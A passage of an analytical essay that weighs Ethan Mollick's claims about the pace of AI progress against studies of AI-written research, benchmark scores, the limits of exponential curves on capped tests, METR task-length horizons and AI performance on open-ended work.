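A reader with good judgement clearly improved the paper with a little feedback, without writing any of it. According to an appendix, which doesn't name the reader, they objected that the failed predictions alone were of limited interest. Fable responded by comparing the effect of dollars raised with that of performance against the goal, and this became the paper's central contrast. The extra checks on the 548 projects and the split halves also followed a reader's request.

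### Better at execution than ideas

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) found a similar imbalance on a much larger scale. It compared 912 economics papers that AI wrote without human help to 41 papers from two leading journals. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on the quality of their ideas and 0.90 higher on execution. Li attributes about 71% of the total gap to ideas, which is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two figures. Robustness checks, which test whether a result survives changes in method, did not differ significantly.

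About 74% of the AI papers also used the same design, which compares changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that didn't. The share among human papers was 24%. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

However, language models did all of the scoring. The models that judged ideas had learned from where earlier papers were published, so they may favour the kind of work that top journals already like. A paper can also fall well short of the standard of the *American Economic Review* and still be good work for a second-year student.

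AI does better when someone else supplies the question. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and economists estimated the same causal effects. Their median estimates were similar, but the economists' estimates included more extreme values. AI reviewers ranked the AI papers above the human ones, though the ranking would be more convincing if people had done it.

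A person did check the work in a smaller test by Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, who described it to Grossmann (2026) in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* Hall had Claude Code update his earlier paper on whether mailing a ballot to every voter helps one party, while another researcher did the same by hand. Claude reproduced the original results exactly. It left out some elections for governor and senator, and got the policy's date right for 29 of 30 additional California counties. The researcher checking the work had at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth. None of these errors changed the estimates much.

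Claude did worst when it had to devise new analyses. These contained no invented results and would have fit in a typical social science paper, but Hall said he would have told a graduate student to redo them.

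## Was Mollick right that progress had not slowed?

Mollick was right, at least for the kinds of work that people know how to measure. In the Gemini essay, he wrote that "we have not yet seen a significant slowdown in AI's continued development." This is a modest claim, because steady progress is enough to make it true. In 2026 he called the improvement exponential, which is harder to defend.

### The Deep Think forecast

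Mollick doubted that Gemini 3 could beat GPT-5 Pro, but suspected this would change with its "inevitable Deep Think version". In Deep Think mode, the model explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers.

Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think sixteen days later. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reported scores of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard academic questions, and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which contains abstract reasoning puzzles. Doshi called the mode "industry leading" on both. If that was correct, it had overtaken GPT-5 Pro on those tests, but the announcement gave no competitors' scores. Mollick was right about the release and probably right about the ranking, though two tests chosen by Google are weak evidence for the ranking.

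In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced an upgrade that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Thinking on both tests in the comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, which leaves out GPT-5 Pro. Since December, Deep Think had gained 39.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so how fast AI seemed to improve over those two months depended on the benchmark.

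### What the harbour town could measure

The starship game can't show whether progress slowed, because it compares only 2022 with 2025, and detecting a change of pace takes at least three dates. If AI had improved quickly until the end of 2024 and hardly at all afterwards, the contrast with the otter tweet would have looked just as impressive.

Mollick's harbour-town test of April 2026 was better in this respect because it covered a series of models, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Mollick found that only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the others just replaced old buildings with new ones. GPT-5.5 Pro took 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

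The newest model did something the earlier ones hadn't, but we can't tell how much better it was. Mollick didn't score the results, and a small improvement may be enough to get a model from swapping buildings to simulating a town. The time saved is a measurement, but it partly depends on the computers OpenAI uses to run the model. In the same review, Mollick wrote that capability gains "appear to be accelerating" and that the leaps were growing with each release. To support that, he would have to compare the sizes of the leaps, which can't be done from a gallery of harbour towns.

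### Exponential growth and the 100% ceiling

By then, Mollick had attributed the new agents to "rapid exponential improvement in AI abilities" in *The Shape of the Thing*. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every equal period, such as by doubling every year. In his March post, he cited a well-known graph of the length of tasks AI can complete and his own charts of four benchmarks, to which he had fitted exponential curves. He wrote that the scores showed few signs of slowing, "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test."

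A Substack essay, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, argued that this exception undermines the claim. All four benchmarks give scores as percentages, so no model can score above 100%, but an exponential curve keeps rising.

| Benchmark | What it tests | When Mollick's curve reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Questions that stump graduate students outside their field | End of 2025 |
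| Pencil Puzzle Bench | 20 types of logic puzzle | April 2026 |
| GDPval | Professional tasks, judged against experts' work | About 21 April 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | Early 2027 |

The GDPval date can be checked from the fitted curve, which stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days. At that rate it would reach 100% after about 48 days (237 × log₂(100/87)). About 33 days later it would reach 110%, which is impossible because the score is the percentage of comparisons in which AI matches or beats experts.

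The essay instead proposes an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly, speeds up, then levels off towards a ceiling. This fits the charts better. Mollick's exponential curve for GPQA Diamond overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models, and the most recent gain on GDPval, 12 points, was the smallest so far. According to the essay, Mollick had conceded in a post on X that he "technically" meant logistic improvement, but he left that out of the newsletter.

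The critique is right about the curves, but it wrongly takes their S-shape as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. Scores on any test with a maximum have to flatten near the top. A child whose spelling marks go from 60 to 95 to 99 may have learned just as much in the second term as in the first.

GDPval shows how much depends on the way we count. The 12-point gain took OpenAI's models from about 71% to 83% in roughly three months. The share of comparisons they lost fell from 29% to 17%, and their odds of at least a tie rose from 2.4 to 1 to 4.9 to 1, which is a doubling. This is how a logistic curve behaves. If p is the score as a fraction, then

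p/(1 − p) = e^(k(t − t₀))

where t is time, t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the speed. The odds on the left grow exponentially even while the score levels off. Someone counting points would say that progress on GDPval was slowing, and someone counting odds would say that it was doubling every quarter.

### Task lengths

A measure without a maximum avoids this problem. The graph Mollick cited in March comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts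 it would succeed half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works on them.

On this measure, progress was speeding up before Gemini 3. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. At the 2025 rate, the time horizon grows about 6.5-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the historical rate. The author was still a little underwhelmed, having seen a case for much faster progress that year.

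The growth continued after the Gemini essay. In October 2026, Mollick counted eight doublings since GPT-4's release in early 2023, from four minutes to 17 hours, which implies a doubling about every four and a half months.

The 17-hour figure is the least certain number in this calculation. It seems to refer to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose time horizon METR put at at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. But even if the true figure was 8.5 hours, there were seven doublings instead of eight, or one about every five months, which is still faster than the historical rate.

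*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and reached a similar conclusion. METR left people's failed attempts out of its task lengths, and counting them raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches all the tasks by the same factor shifts every model's time horizon without changing how quickly the models improve. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be off too.

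Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the results for 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with twice the time horizon is thus not necessarily twice as capable. But the finding supports Mollick's claim, because the models kept up the pace after their time horizons passed 30 minutes.

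The Substack essay raised a different objection to METR's graph, that the growth might mainly reflect labs letting their models run for longer. Spending at the frontier has risen. On the pencil puzzles, GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt at its highest setting, while GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 at a medium setting. However, the price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply. By Mollick's figures, a correct answer on the GPQA questions once cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, 750 times less. More spending explains part of the gains at the frontier, but it can't explain why matching older results now costs so much less.

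METR considered fitting a logistic curve to its data but decided against it because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, and a later plateau can't be ruled out from METR's graph. Mollick accepted in March that AI progress might stall, but wrote that he "wouldn't bet on it", partly because the labs were using AI to build better AI.

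### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale with no maximum. The best scores have risen in roughly a straight line, which became steeper in mid-2024. Gemini 3 came out more than a year later, so a lasting slowdown in late 2025 should have made the line flatter again.

A straight line isn't exponential growth, so someone could accept all of Epoch's figures, agree with Mollick that progress hadn't slowed, and still reject what he wrote in March. But the index can't prove him wrong about exponential growth, because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it twice as capable as a model that scores 75. The index is better suited to showing whether the pace has changed, but even that assumes a point represents the same gain in capability at 150 as at 130.

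### Checkable and open-ended work

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with gradable answers. METR's tasks had clear success criteria that a computer could check, and METR says the agents did worse on messier tasks.

The way labs train models helps explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it can take years to learn whether the choice was good.

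A month after Mollick wrote that METR's benchmark had run out, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

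Mollick has noticed the same gap in fiction. In April he had GPT-5.5 write and illustrate a 101-page roleplaying game, and he liked the setting and the rules. But the prose had the faults he knew from earlier models, including strange metaphors, too many ornate sentences and characters who all spoke in the same clipped way. In October he called AI "still quite a bad long-form writer" in the same post that counted the eight doublings, and none of the benchmarks he charts would show this weakness.

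Models have kept improving at open-ended work, however. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2, a newer version of Fable, to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

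In the same trial, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable proposed a service to tell equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid, and estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan after a semester. Running a business is an open-ended task whose results can eventually be measured, but he stopped the experiment before Fable could try, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return.
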